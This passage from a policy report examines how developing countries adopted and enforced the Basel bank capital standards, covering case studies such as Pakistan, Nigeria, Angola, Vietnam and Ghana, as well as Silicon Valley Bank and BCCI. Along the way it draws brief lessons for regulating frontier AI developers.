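| Forbearance | 3.2% | Knows about the shortfall and takes no action |
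| Cosmetic compliance | 8% | Allows accounting rules that hide the loss |
| Inability to enforce | 8% | Lacks the staff or information to find the loss |

The situations in the last two rows look identical from outside, but the regulator intends only one of them. To tell them apart, a researcher has to establish what the regulator knew, whether its enforcement improved when the regulator's skills did, and whether it enforced other rules in the same period.

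Chey compared how Japan, South Korea and Taiwan applied Basel I between 1988 and 2003. All three complied formally for most of that time, but Japan's compliance was cosmetic throughout. Only Taiwan, in the early 1990s, and South Korea, from the late 1990s, complied fully. Pressure from markets and other governments produced formal compliance but could not produce full compliance, which required domestic pressure. That domestic pressure worked only where the authorities were independent and had the capacity to deal with banks that fell short.

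Chey judges South Korea after 1997 more favourably than Walter does, most likely because Walter also examined corporate governance and financial disclosure, while Chey looked only at the capital rules. Japan's mock compliance cannot have come from a shortage of money, because Japan was a rich member of the Basel Committee.

### Pakistan: weak capacity, then real enforcement

Natalya Naqvi's chapter on Pakistan in Jones's book describes three periods in which different groups pushed for adoption. In the first, the World Bank made further lending conditional on Pakistan bringing its capital rules into line with the 8% minimum. It set this condition in 1997, and the central bank, the State Bank of Pakistan, issued Basel I rules that November. Compliance lagged at first, especially among small banks, because of limited capacity. The same reform programmes made the central bank more independent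 and paid for an international consultant to train its supervisors and help recruit new ones.

From 1999 the central bank took over. Pakistan's leaders wanted the country's banks to earn money abroad, and they appointed central bank governors who had made their careers at the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank. The central bank published its timetable for Basel II in March 2005, less than a year after the Basel Committee agreed the accord. It adopted nine of the ten components almost word for word, including capital calculations for derivatives that barely existed in Pakistan.

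Domestic banks thought this was too fast. In the central bank's 2003 survey, 49% said that Basel II should wait until 2008. But many were still recovering from losses or being privatized, and they had little political influence. One consultant recalled the governor, Ishrat Hussain, telling banks that could not comply that he would find them a buyer. The central bank also wanted fewer and larger banks, and the new rules helped it get them. Between 2001 and 2006, 21 financial institutions merged or changed owners.

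After the global financial crisis, Pakistan's central bank lost some of its enthusiasm for the Basel standards because Basel II had not prevented the crisis. The five largest banks, by then profitable, mostly private and keen to protect their foreign branches, now lobbied for more advanced methods than the central bank offered. The central bank still adopted Basel III and made parts of it stricter than the original, partly to repair the country's reputation after the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, had blacklisted Pakistan.

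By the end of 2016, both large and small banks met the mandatory rules, according to Naqvi's interviews with regulators, bankers and consultants. The IMF and World Bank broadly agree in their assessments that banks have genuinely complied since the mid-2000s. The early failures therefore came mainly from inability, and eased as the central bank gained staff, independence and the will to fine banks or take away their licences.

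Even enforced rules could fit local risks poorly. Naqvi's interviewees complained that Basel II left out two of the largest risks in Pakistani banking: heavy holdings of government debt and the concentration of lending in a few industrial groups.

### Nigeria: a central bank reluctant to act

Nigeria's central bank set a minimum capital ratio of 7.5% in 1990 and had raised it to 10% by 2003. Florence Dafe, who wrote the Nigeria chapter, found that regulators were the main supporters of Basel II. Governor Joseph Sanusi, a former banker, argued that Nigerian banks could not compete abroad under weaker rules. In 2001 the central bank and the deposit insurer set up a joint committee to plan the change.

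The work stopped in 2004, when a new governor, Charles Soludo, forced the banks to merge instead. He raised the minimum capital for a bank from about $15 million to $190 million, and the number of banks fell from 89 to 25. Some of the survivors had combined with other weak banks or raised their new capital through doubtful lending. In 2009 examiners found that ten banks, with about a third of the banking system's assets, were insolvent or short of capital.

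Soludo's successor, Sanusi Lamido Sanusi, dealt with the failed banks and returned to Basel II, which came into force in 2014. The central bank allowed only the simple methods. It refused large banks' requests to use internal models because it doubted its ability to check them and did not trust the banks' data. Its limited capacity led to a narrower rule that supervisors could realistically apply.

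Then the oil price fell, after many Nigerian banks had lent heavily to oil companies. By 2017 four of the 22 commercial banks were officially below the minimum capital ratio, and people in the industry believed the true number was higher. The central bank did not force these banks to meet the ratio, and it did not enforce the extra capital requirement it had set for the largest banks. In 2015 it withdrew the 125% risk weight on oil and gas loans that it had introduced a year earlier. At the 10% minimum ratio, that weight had required banks to hold 12.5 of capital for every 100 lent, compared with 10 under the ordinary weight for company loans.

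Regulators told Dafe that they feared a loss of confidence in the banks and damage to jobs and lending. Nigeria's central bank has a legal duty to support economic development as well as financial stability, and these goals conflicted. Politicians, sometimes after lobbying by the banks, also pressed the central bank not to intervene.

Some of Nigeria's rules went unenforced mainly because its supervisors were unwilling to use their powers. In 2002 the IMF and the World Bank judged the country compliant or largely compliant with 14 of the 25 Core Principles then in force, and in 2012 with 18. Their assessors still warned in 2012 that the central bank's "willingness to act may still be weak". Supervisors had become more skilled but not much more willing to act. They were also stretched, and some banks hid the state of their accounts, but these limits on their ability mattered less.

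### Angola: a regulator that politicians kept weak

Rebecca Engebretsen and Ricardo Soares de Oliveira call their chapter on Angola "For the English to see", after an 1826 treaty in which Brazil promised Britain that it would end the slave trade without intending to do so. Angola adopted a minimum capital ratio of 10% in 1991 but enforced it erratically. Members of the ruling party, military figures and their relatives owned shares in private banks, and the largest state bank lent to senior politicians and officers, often without collateral. With oil revenue, the government did not need to impress foreign investors or accept much advice from the IMF.

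This changed when the oil price collapsed, briefly in 2008 and for longer from 2014, and foreign banks began to stop handling Angola's dollar payments. The government wanted to show that it was cleaning up the banks. Between 2014 and 2016 the central bank drafted 41 new regulations, including Basel II rules that came into force in 2016. Large private banks moved first. Smaller banks had until the end of 2017 to meet the new capital requirements, and the central bank later gave some banks until December 2018. By 2017, 30% of the largest state bank's lending was bad loans.

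Some rules stayed on paper because regulators were unable to apply them. In 2012 assessors found Angola compliant or largely compliant with only eight of the 25 Core Principles, and the IMF concluded that the central bank did not clearly understand how banks did business or what risks they ran. But the country's leaders had caused much of that weakness. In the 1990s they deliberately undermined the central bank so that the president could spend oil revenue as he chose, and politicians with stakes in banks had no reason to strengthen it later.

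The collapse of BESA, the country's leading lender, suggests that better information would not have been enough. BESA failed in 2014 with $5.7 billion of bad loans and could not identify many of the borrowers. An official at an international institution told the researchers that everyone could see something was wrong. Regulators had hesitated to intervene because the president was directly involved.

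### Vietnam: a crisis that reformers did not want to expose

Vietnam's first attempt failed partly through inexperience. The State Bank of Vietnam, the central bank, misread Basel I, and its 1999 rules applied the 8% minimum to Tier 1 capital alone instead of total capital. Banks had less than a month to prepare. When the State Bank corrected the definition in 2005, it gave state-owned banks, but not private banks, three extra years to comply.

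Que-Giang Tran-Thi and Tu-Anh Vu-Thanh explain Vietnam's handling of the Basel banking standards as the result of a contest within the Communist Party. Reformers wanted to use international commitments to discipline the state-owned banks, while conservatives wanted to keep control over lending. In 2006, as Vietnam prepared to join the World Trade Organization, the prime minister ordered the State Bank to apply Basel I by 2010 and Basel II afterwards.

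A property bubble then burst, and by the end of 2011 the rating agency Fitch put bad loans at 13% of lending, while most banks were reporting less than 3%. Weak banks that the authorities later had to restructure or sell reported capital ratios above 10%, in some cases up to 30%, while stronger banks reported about 10%. Even the reformers now preferred to wait, because accurate figures would have shown how weak many banks were and made the crisis worse.

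The State Bank evidently knew which banks were in trouble. In 2011 it sorted them into four groups by health, allowed the soundest to expand lending by 17% a year and barred the riskiest from making new loans. It kept the list secret. It enforced this crude rule of its own while accepting capital figures it had reason to disbelieve. It also represented the state as owner of the largest banks, which gave it a further reason not to expose them.

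The main problem during the crisis was therefore unwillingness, but the State Bank was also short of skilled staff throughout. By its own assessment, it fully met only four of the 25 Core Principles and largely met another nine. It tried again from 2014, first with ten pilot banks and then with a Basel II rule for all banks, due to take effect in January 2020.

The researchers finished their interviews in Nigeria, Angola and Vietnam before these last measures could have much effect. Their findings on mock compliance describe the years up to about 2018 and may not describe how the three countries supervise their banks now.

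### Ethiopia: a decision not to adopt

Ethiopia kept rules based on Basel I and adopted nothing from Basel II or III, although donors and the IMF had made its supervisors familiar with both. Toni Weis, who wrote the Ethiopia chapter, says this was because the government wanted political control over finance. It hoped to industrialise as South Korea and other East Asian economies had, by steering credit to chosen industries. Ethiopia also had the least internationalised banking sector of the eleven cases. The government had no need to adopt the newer standards on paper, because neither its banks nor its development plans depended on impressing foreigners.

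By the time Weis wrote, Ethiopia's domestic banks were struggling to finance further growth and pressure to open the sector to foreign capital was building. If Ethiopia opens the sector, its politicians may come to value the signal as much as politicians in Ghana and Rwanda did.

### Capacity or politics?

Limited capacity is the most obvious explanation for partial adoption. Jones and Zeitz tested it against others using data on their 100 jurisdictions. They considered the complexity of the rules, the politics of the banking sector, and whether a country had the credit rating agencies and capital markets the rules depend on. The extent of adoption was strongly and consistently associated with the size of the financial sector relative to the economy. It was also associated with the quality of regulation in the country, the international reach of its banks and a market-oriented approach to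 finance.

These results fit either explanation. A country with a large financial sector probably has better-staffed supervisors, but it also has more use for complex rules and more banks with an interest in foreign markets. Jones and Zeitz had only 100 jurisdictions, so they ran simple regressions, which they describe as proofs of concept. Their data also leave out enforcement.

The case studies separate the two explanations better, because they follow each country over time. Ghana's policy changed with the party in office, Nigeria's stopped and restarted with a new governor, and Vietnam's reversed during a crisis. A regulator's staff and skills change slowly, so capacity can hardly account for such sudden shifts. It does help explain which components a regulator chose once it had decided to adopt something, as when Nigeria refused to allow internal models. Jones also cites a later statistical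 study, published with Zeitz in 2019, that identifies contact with other regulators as a major driver of Basel II's spread.

The distinction matters for frontier AI because a regulator that cannot enforce a rule needs different remedies from one that is unwilling to. Training, simpler duties and longer deadlines can help a regulator that wants to enforce a rule but cannot, as was the case in Pakistan in the late 1990s. They would have made little difference to BESA, where officials had ample warning and did not act. A government might likewise pass a frontier AI law to reassure investors and then leave developers' incident reports unread, and a count of countries with AI laws would not reveal this.

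Lighter duties for countries with weak regulators could also give politicians who benefit from weak oversight one more reason to keep the regulator weak, as Angola's leaders did with their central bank.

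## What followed for bank capital, lending and stability

The Basel standards are mainly meant to make banks hold more capital, but Basel II changed bank capital very little in most countries outside the Committee. In a 2011 World Bank survey of regulators in countries outside the Committee, only 15% reported a significant effect on capital, according to Jones and Zeitz. Where capital changed, it typically rose. The effects on lending and bank safety are harder to measure, and findings differ between studies.

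### Capital that banks already held

Many banks in poorer countries held far more capital than Basel required before their regulators adopted any of its standards. Some regulators, including more than a third of those in Africa, had set higher minimums. Banks in volatile economies also choose to hold extra capital. The Center for Global Development's *Making Basel III Work for Emerging Markets and Developing Economies* (2019) traces this volatility to causes including dependence on commodity prices, loans concentrated in a few sectors and political instability.

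Basel III's stricter definition of capital was fairly easy for banks in emerging and developing countries to meet, because most of their capital was already in common shares and retained earnings. Jones and Zeitz cite a World Bank study of 127 banks in 42 of these countries, which estimated that the strictest version would disqualify about 10% of core capital on average. A bank with core capital of 12 against risk-weighted assets of 100 would have 10.8 left, more than the 7 that Basel III sets, including the buffer. In Latin America and the Caribbean the estimated loss reached 30%, which would leave the same bank with 8.4.

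Basel II cut required capital for the largest banks by almost 30% in some Committee countries, mainly by letting them use internal models, which most regulators outside the Committee did not allow.

After the global financial crisis, bank capital rose most in rich countries. *Bank Regulation and Supervision Ten Years after the Global Financial Crisis* (Anginer, Bertay and colleagues, 2019) compared regulators' answers to two rounds of a World Bank survey. In high-income members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, average capital rose from 14.6% of risk-weighted assets in 2010 to 18.7% in 2016. The average in developing countries did not change by a statistically significant amount, possibly because it had started higher.

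Part of the rise in rich countries' capital ratios came from the denominator, risk-weighted assets. Anginer and colleagues found, in data on more than 20,000 banks, that capital as a share of total assets improved much less than the risk-weighted ratio, while risk-weighted assets shrank relative to total assets, especially at the largest banks. If the example bank keeps its 8 of capital while its risk-weighted assets fall from 100 to 80, its ratio rises from 8% to 10% without any new capital. The bank may have bought safer assets or found a way to apply lower weights to the same ones.

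The number of countries that let banks count hybrid debt, subordinated debt and gains from revaluing their assets as Tier 1 capital also rose after 2010. Bank supervision grew more complex over the same period, but the number, training and experience of supervisors did not keep pace.

A capital requirement that banks already exceed has little effect at first, but it stops them from later letting their capital fall below it. Similarly, a law that requires frontier AI developers to publish safety frameworks would change little for a company that already publishes one, but the company could no longer withdraw its framework if a competitor did.

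### Lending

Suppose a bank has 100 of company loans and 6 of capital when the regulator begins to enforce the 8% minimum. The bank can raise another 2 of capital, or it can shrink its lending to 75, since 6 ÷ 75 = 8%. If it cannot find investors, its borrowers lose a quarter of their credit.

In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Bank Capital Requirements in Emerging Economies*, Chiuri, Ferri and Majnoni (2001) tested whether enforcing Basel I led banks in emerging economies to lend less. Earlier research had confirmed this effect only for the Group of Ten. They concluded that it did, and that enforcement may well have slowed or shrunk total credit. They advised regulators to phase in higher requirements carefully. Their result would not apply to a country that practised mock compliance, because its banks never had to find the capital.

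*Basel III Implementation and SME Financing* (Fišera, Horváth and Melecký, 2019), a World Bank paper on small and medium-sized firms, provides the most detailed evidence on Basel III in developing countries. It uses surveys in which managers rate how easily their firm can get finance, on a scale where 5 is best. The data cover 32 countries, 20 of which enter the main regressions. The paper compares the change in ratings in countries that had adopted Basel III's definition of capital, mostly in 2013, with the change in countries that had not (a difference-in-differences design). The regressions also control for the type of firm, the state of the banks, the country's income, financial crises and how well the country's courts enforce contracts.

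Ratings in the adopting countries worsened by 0.24 to 0.59 points relative to the others. The average rating was 3.43, and the effect equals about a third of the standard deviation of firms' answers. That is enough to move Peru from 3.8 down to Ukraine's level of 3.4.

The evidence is less clear on which firms lost out. Among the 2,808 firms that answered both before and after adoption, those with a bank account but no loan reported a significant worsening, while those that already had a loan did not. But in the larger sample of 16,462 responses, mostly from different firms in each round, the two groups suffered about equally. Firm size, firm age and the banks' initial capital made no reliable difference. The effect also lost statistical significance in some versions of the analysis when Fišera and colleagues left out the African countries.

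*Basel III implementation and SME financing*, the three economists' summary on the World Bank's blog, suggests that the effect may have arisen because banks shifted towards unsecured loans, presumably short-term ones, and demanded much more collateral for other loans.

These results are a limited guide to low-capacity countries. The surveys record managers' opinions, not how much banks lent, and cover only the first few years. The adopters also include Argentina, India, Indonesia and Turkey, all members of the Basel Committee, whose supervisors have more resources than those of most poor countries. The Financial Stability Board found in 2019 that the effect on small firms in the G20 economies was weak and short-lived, and that access to finance worsened only where banks had started with the least capital.

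Recent work has done little to settle the matter. Fišera, Horváth and Melecký (2025) published their study, *The effect of Basel III implementation on SME access to financing*, in an academic journal. Mamyrbekova (2025) takes a more favourable view of the standards in a master's thesis, *How do key Basel III components impact bank lending across countries?*, and suggests that banks with ample capital and liquid assets may keep lending, especially in times of stress. The thesis relies on country-level averages, so it carries less weight than a study that follows individual firms.

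The favourable and unfavourable results can both be right, because they describe different periods. Banks may cut lending while they build up capital and then lend more steadily once they have it. A safer bank can also borrow more cheaply from foreign lenders, who have no deposit insurance to protect them. Early cuts in lending would still matter more in poor countries, where extra credit, the Center for Global Development argues, brings much larger economic and social gains than in rich ones. This is a reason to give low-capacity countries longer deadlines even if their regulators could enforce the rules immediately.

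### Whether better supervision meant sounder banks

The official advice to meet the Core Principles before adopting newer capital standards assumes that countries complying with the principles have sounder banks. *Basel Core Principles and Bank Risk* (Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache, 2010) tested this assumption with data on more than 3,000 banks in 86 countries.

They measured a bank's soundness by its Z-score, which shows how far profits would have to fall before losses used up the bank's capital:

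Z = (return on assets + capital ÷ total assets) ÷ standard deviation of the return on assets

The example bank has 8 of capital and 200 of assets, so its capital equals 4% of its assets. If its return on assets averages 1% with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, its Z-score is (1 + 4) ÷ 1 = 5. This means its return would have to fall five standard deviations below average to wipe out its capital.

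Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache found no robust link between Z-scores and a country's compliance with the Core Principles, either overall or for individual groups of principles. They also found none when they calculated a Z-score for the whole banking system. These results complicate the case for putting supervision before complex rules.

A later study, *Basel Compliance and Financial Stability* (Bitar, Ben Naceur and colleagues, 2017), found the opposite in a narrower group of countries. It started from a sample of 761 banks in 19 developing countries between 1999 and 2013. Conventional banks had higher Z-scores where compliance was better, and this held for at least five of the seven chapters of the principles. The link was weaker for Islamic banks, which do not charge interest.

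Most of the effect came through the capital part of the Z-score. Supervisors who follow the principles seem to get banks to hold more capital, which raises the Z-score by definition. But the extra capital makes a bank safer only if it is real. If the example bank has failed to write off 5 of bad loans, its true capital is 3, its true assets are 195 and its true Z-score is about 2.5, but anyone who trusts its accounts will calculate a Z-score of 5.

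Bitar and colleagues also describe two earlier studies that help explain the disagreement. In 2014, Klomp and de Haan studied 400 banks in 70 developing and emerging countries and found that regulation and supervision reduced risk where the country's institutions were better. In 2001, Sundararajan and colleagues concluded from a study of 25 countries that adopting international standards was not enough to make banks sound. Both findings fit the case studies of Nigeria and Angola, where good rules had little effect on banks that nobody was prepared to discipline. The findings also suggest that an average across 86 countries could hide a benefit that appears only in some of them.

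### Why cause is hard to establish

Governments choose when to adopt Basel rules, so adoption is not random. Fišera and colleagues found that larger economies and G20 members were more likely to adopt Basel III, while countries with many foreign-owned banks were less likely to. These traits may also affect how easily a firm can borrow. They therefore estimated how likely each country was to adopt and adjusted their results for it, but this can only account for measured differences.

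The paper's figures for banks before and after adoption show the difficulty. The last column gives the change among the adopters minus the change among the other countries, in percentage points.

| Average across countries | Adopters, 2012 | Adopters, 2016 | Others, 2012 | Others, 2016 | Difference in changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ÷ risk-weighted assets | 17.03% | 17.26% | 19.43% | 18.20% | +1.46 |
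| Capital ÷ total assets | 11.85% | 11.83% | 13.26% | 11.28% | +1.96 |
| Bad loans ÷ all loans | 2.57% | 4.09% | 8.30% | 10.02% | −0.20 |

Capital in the countries that adopted Basel III barely moved, so the apparent gain in the first two rows comes entirely from the decline in the other countries. Crediting Basel III with that gain requires assuming that capital in the adopting countries would otherwise have fallen just as much. This is a strong assumption, because the other countries began with more than three times the share of bad loans.

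The third row shows that bad loans rose slightly less among the adopters in percentage points, but much faster relative to their starting level.

Statistical power is also lower than you might expect from the number of firms. The main regressions use thousands of responses, but from only 20 countries, and countries decided whether to adopt. Many of these countries introduced a liquidity rule at about the same time as the new definition of capital, so Fišera and colleagues could not separate the two effects.

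Data quality is also a problem, especially where supervisors are weakest. A study using the capital ratios that Vietnamese banks reported around 2011 would have ranked some of the worst banks as the safest. Better supervision can also make a country look worse for a time, because inspectors find bad loans that the banks had hidden. Fišera and colleagues suggest that the rise in the adopters' share of bad loans to about 4% may reflect a normal level of risk, if banks were reporting correctly.

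Because of these problems, a finding of no effect, such as Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache's, is weak evidence that supervision does nothing, and positive findings deserve similar caution. Individual cases can show the order of events, but they have their own problems.

### Ghana's bank closures

Ghana had taken no steps towards Basel II by 2015, according to Jones and Zeitz. In December 2016 the New Patriotic Party, which favoured the Basel standards, won the general election. Over the 17 months from August 2017, the central bank withdrew the licences of nine banks.

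| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2015–16 | The Bank of Ghana reviews banks' assets during an IMF programme and finds several banks short of capital |
| August 2017 | It closes UT Bank and Capital Bank and transfers their deposits to a larger bank |
| September 2017 | It raises the minimum capital for a bank from 120 million to 400 million cedis, due by the end of 2018 |
| August 2018 | It closes five more banks and moves their business to a new state-owned bank |
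| January 2019 | It closes two more banks as the deadline passes, and its new rules based on Basel II and III take full effect |

The new Basel rules set a minimum ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets, whereas the other new requirement was a fixed 400 million cedis (about $90 million at the time) for every bank. A small bank with 150 million cedis of capital and 1,000 million of risk-weighted assets would have had a ratio of 15%, almost twice the international minimum, but would still have had to raise another 250 million, merge or give up its licence.

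The Basel rules are unlikely to have caused the closures, because seven of the nine banks had lost their licences before the rules took full effect. The Bank of Ghana said that UT Bank and Capital Bank owed far more than they owned. It reported that shareholders of uniBank, one of the five banks closed in August 2018, and people connected to them had taken out 5.3 billion cedis, about three-quarters of the bank's assets. It also found that some banks had obtained their licences with capital that did not exist. Losses of this kind build up over years and are discovered when a supervisor investigates.

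The fixed minimum itself pushed several smaller banks into mergers, and a government-backed fund put capital into others that could not raise the money privately. By January 2019 Ghana had 23 banks, down from more than 30. Some owners of the closed banks disputed the Bank of Ghana's account and blamed politics. The change of government, the IMF programme and the appointment of a new central bank governor came within a few years of each other, so nobody can say with confidence which of them made the Bank of Ghana act.

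After the closures, the remaining banks were still exposed to losses on government debt. In December 2022 the government, unable to pay its debts, asked holders of its domestic bonds to accept lower and later payments, and banks held large amounts of these bonds. Such bonds can carry a risk weight of zero, so the capital ratio may not require banks to hold any capital against these losses.

In its review of 2024, the Bank of Ghana described banks' resilience to bad loans after the restructuring as relatively weak, according to the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline. The central bank attributed the still-high level of bad loans to the delayed effects of the pandemic and the country's recent economic troubles. It promised more on-site supervision and regular reviews of loan books so that banks would recognise losses early.

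### Silicon Valley Bank

Despite its supervisory resources, the United States eased its rules for mid-sized banks a few years before one of them collapsed. In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold at which a bank automatically faces the strictest federal rules from $50 billion to $250 billion. In 2019 the Federal Reserve used the discretion this gave it to sort large banks into four categories, an approach officials called "tailoring", with the lightest duties for most banks between $100 billion and $250 billion.

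Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups and their investors, grew from about $71 billion of assets at the end of 2019 to more than $200 billion two years later. It put much of the new money into long-term government-backed bonds, which lost market value when interest rates rose in 2022. By the end of that year its unrealised losses were about $17 billion, more than its roughly $16 billion of shareholders' equity. Yet it reported a ratio of common equity to risk-weighted assets of about 12%.

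On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of bonds and needed new capital. Deposit insurance did not cover most of its customers' money, and the next day they withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits. They had asked for another $100 billion by the morning of 10 March, when California's bank regulator closed the bank.

In an April 2023 review led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision, the Federal Reserve blamed Silicon Valley Bank's failure first on the bank's managers, and then on supervisors who had not grasped the danger or acted firmly on the problems they found. It also concluded that tailoring had weakened the standards, made them more complicated and encouraged supervisors to be less assertive.

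| Rule | Before tailoring | After tailoring | Likely difference for Silicon Valley Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquidity coverage ratio | Applied in full | Did not apply | The bank would have fallen about 9% short in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023 |
| Losses on bonds available for sale | Reduced capital | Bank could leave them out | Capital lower by about $1.9 billion |
| Losses on bonds the bank meant to keep to maturity, about $15 billion | Did not reduce capital | Did not reduce capital | None |
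| Federal Reserve stress test | Sooner | First one due in 2024 | Uncertain, since the main 2022 scenario assumed falling interest rates |

Randal Quarles, who oversaw the 2019 rules as Barr's predecessor, rejected the claim that tailoring had contributed to the failure. Michelle Bowman, then a Federal Reserve governor, also blamed poor management and supervision. The table partly supports them, because the largest losses would have stayed out of the bank's capital under either set of rules. The liquidity coverage ratio is based on 30 days of stress, but the bank faced demands for about 85% of its deposits in two days.

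Barr argues that the older rules would have led to earlier action. A bank that fails its liquidity test has to report the shortfall and correct it, which gives supervisors a clear breach to act on. Under those rules, Silicon Valley Bank would have had to hold more cash or short-term bonds in 2022, which would have reduced its losses when rates rose. This is plausible, but it assumes that supervisors would have enforced the rule promptly, and their record at this bank was poor. The bank had 31 open supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times the number at similar banks.

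Tailoring therefore probably removed a useful warning without being the main reason the bank failed. The Federal Reserve had trained examiners, legal powers and access to the bank's books, and its staff had noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk. But it was stretched, as its supervisory workforce shrank by 3% between 2016 and 2022 while the banking industry's assets grew by 37%.

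The bank's growth also showed a weakness in sorting firms by size. When the bank moved to a higher category, it got a new team of supervisors and new duties that phased in over time, so oversight changed more slowly than the bank did. Frontier AI developers can move up a tier even faster, because a single training run can be enough.

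## How weak bank supervision in one country harmed others

When Ghana closed nine banks between 2017 and 2019, the cost fell mainly on its own government, savers and shareholders. Banking crises in small countries usually end that way, because a country with few foreign lenders and no banks abroad has few ways to pass on its losses. But Thailand's devaluation in 1997 set off an immediate chain reaction in other countries, although Thailand produced less than 1% of world output, while Argentina's default in 2001 did not. *The Unholy Trinity of Financial Contagion* (Kaminsky, Reinhart and Végh, 2003) argues that a crisis spreads quickly when it follows a surge of foreign lending, surprises investors and hits heavily indebted lenders with money in several countries, who then pull out of all of them.

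By that test, weak supervision in most poor countries mainly endangers their own citizens. The exception is a small jurisdiction that is the legal home of a bank with customers in dozens of other countries, since its supervisor is responsible for that bank.

### BCCI: a home supervisor with almost nothing to see

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) was founded in 1972 to compete with Western banks and serve mainly developing countries. When it closed in July 1991, it had about 380 offices in nearly 70 countries, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *The Insolvency Liquidation of a Multinational Bank* (1992). *The Regulators*, part of a US Senate report on BCCI, describes how each regulator treated the bank as somebody else's responsibility.

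| Place | What BCCI had there | Position of the local authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | The holding company and the legal seat of a bank with 47 branches in 13 countries | Responsible for the whole group under the Basel Committee's principles |
| Cayman Islands | The legal seat of a second bank with 63 branches in 28 countries | Licensed the bank but did not regulate it |
| London | The operational headquarters and 24 branches | Regarded BCCI as a foreign bank |

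The Committee's revised Concordat of 1983 made the home supervisor responsible for consolidated supervision, which means checking a banking group's capital, loans and risks across all its offices together. BCCI's home supervisor was the Luxembourg Monetary Institute, which later told a British parliamentary committee that 98% of the group's activities fell outside its jurisdiction, according to *International Banking* (1994), a study by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. GAO also cites testimony from BCCI's auditor, Price Waterhouse, that the resources of the Luxembourg and Cayman regulators had not kept up with the group's rapid growth around the world.

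Herring adds in *BCCI & Barings* that Luxembourg had little reason to supervise BCCI more closely. BCCI did no banking business there, and Luxembourg offered the group neither deposit insurance nor emergency loans, so a collapse would cost the country little.

BCCI exploited the division. Herring notes that each of its two banks had its own auditor until the late 1980s, when Price Waterhouse insisted on examining the whole group before it would approve any accounts. According to GAO, BCCI could move a transaction from one subsidiary's books to those of a unit in another country. If the example bank, with 100 of loans and 8 of capital, moved its 5 of bad loans to a sister bank before each inspection, its supervisor would always see a capital ratio above 8%.

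Some supervisors recognised the danger from BCCI's structure alone. By 1976 New York State had turned BCCI away because the bank had no suitable main regulator. In 1985 the Luxembourg institute told BCCI's other supervisors that it could not act as the bank's main regulator, and proposed that BCCI incorporate in Britain so that the Bank of England could take over. The Bank of England did not want to supervise the worldwide business of a bank it had not chartered. Instead, supervisors from Britain, Luxembourg, Spain and Switzerland formed a supervisory college, which first met in 1988 and later gained other members. They shared information, but none of them took charge of supervising the whole group.

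In the spring of 1990 Price Waterhouse warned the Bank of England of large losses and evidence of fraud at BCCI. The Bank of England worked on a rescue with Abu Dhabi, whose ruler and government had become the majority owners. Luxembourg gave BCCI notice in June 1990 to leave within twelve months. A year later, another Price Waterhouse report described fraud so extensive that the auditors could not give an opinion on the accounts. On 5 July 1991 the authorities in Britain, Luxembourg, the Cayman Islands and the United States moved to take control of BCCI's assets.

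*The Regulators* accuses the Bank of England of hiding the losses from a million depositors to keep BCCI open. Lord Justice Bingham, who investigated for the British government, found no cover-up. But he concluded that the Bank of England had relied for too long on Luxembourg to lead BCCI's supervision, according to the government's 1992 statement in Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates.

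Weak home supervision explains only part of the BCCI affair. The US Federal Reserve had ample staff and powers, yet it accepted false assurances that BCCI was not behind the purchase of a large Washington bank. Around the same time, officials at the Atlanta office of an Italian state-owned bank allegedly arranged as much as $4 billion of secret finance for Iraq, even though American examiners supervised the office. A determined fraudster can deceive good supervisors too, but at BCCI no supervisor had a view of the whole bank.

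### Who paid for BCCI

BCCI had 800,000 depositors in 78 countries, according to a report by the French Assemblée nationale. Most of those left waiting for their money were ordinary savers, but several British local authorities and some developing countries' central banks also lost money. The liquidators first expected losses of $10 billion and expected creditors to recover at most ten cents on the dollar. Creditors received their first payment, 24.5% of what BCCI owed them, in December 1996. By June 2003 they had received 75%, largely because of aggressive lawsuits and a contribution from Abu Dhabi.

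How much a depositor lost also depended on the host supervisor. In January 1991 the American authorities raised the assets BCCI had to keep in its US offices to 120% of what those offices owed to outsiders. When the bank closed, those offices had more assets than liabilities, and American law let local creditors claim the assets first. Britain's insurance scheme covered 75% of a saver's first £20,000 in sterling deposits, a maximum of £15,000. Countries outside the college of supervisors complained that being denied its information had added to their residents' losses.

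Financial markets hardly reacted. Herring explains that most sophisticated institutions had already stopped dealing with BCCI and it played only a small part in payment systems. The harm therefore reached foreigners directly, because they were the bank's customers, rather than through the chain reaction that Kaminsky, Reinhart and Végh describe.

### The repairs of 1992

A year after the closure, the Basel Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992) turned parts of the Concordat into four rules. Every international bank must be overseen by a home supervisor capable of consolidated supervision. The bank needs the consent of both its home and host supervisors to open an office abroad. The home supervisor must be able to gather information from the bank's foreign offices. If any of these three conditions is not met, the host may restrict the bank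 or keep it out.

The Committee made an allowance for capacity. Where a home supervisor falls short, the host should consider whether that supervisor is building the abilities it lacks. If it is not, the host should refuse the bank entry, or admit it on restrictive terms and supervise its local offices itself. A country that is trying to improve gets time. In the meantime, the host decides whether the risk is acceptable, and unlike Luxembourg in the 1980s, it has its own depositors to protect.

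A host country can require a foreign bank to operate through a subsidiary instead of a branch. A branch is part of the foreign bank and has no separate capital, while a subsidiary is a local company with its own capital and supervisor. Suppose a bank has 100 of loans at home, 100 of loans abroad and 16 of capital. If it loses 20 on its home loans, it is insolvent, and the depositors of its foreign branch share the loss. If the foreign business is instead a subsidiary with 8 of that capital, it still has 100 of loans to cover 92 of deposits.

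But customers may not wait to find out whether the subsidiary is sound, and the subsidiary may depend on its parent for money. BCCI's separately incorporated bank in Hong Kong went into provisional liquidation 12 days after the rest of the group closed, according to Hong Kong's Commissioner of Banking (1991).

Governments also changed their own laws. A 1991 US act barred the Federal Reserve from approving a foreign bank's new branch unless the bank's home country supervised it comprehensively and on a consolidated basis. GAO judged this stricter than the Committee's version, which leaves the host country some discretion. Britain promised explicit powers to refuse or close banks whose complex structure or secretive location obstructed supervision. The EU followed in June 1995 with what BCL, Luxembourg's central bank, calls the "post-BCCI" directive. In April 1993, Luxembourg passed a new financial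 sector law, which the Assemblée nationale report dismisses as minimalist.

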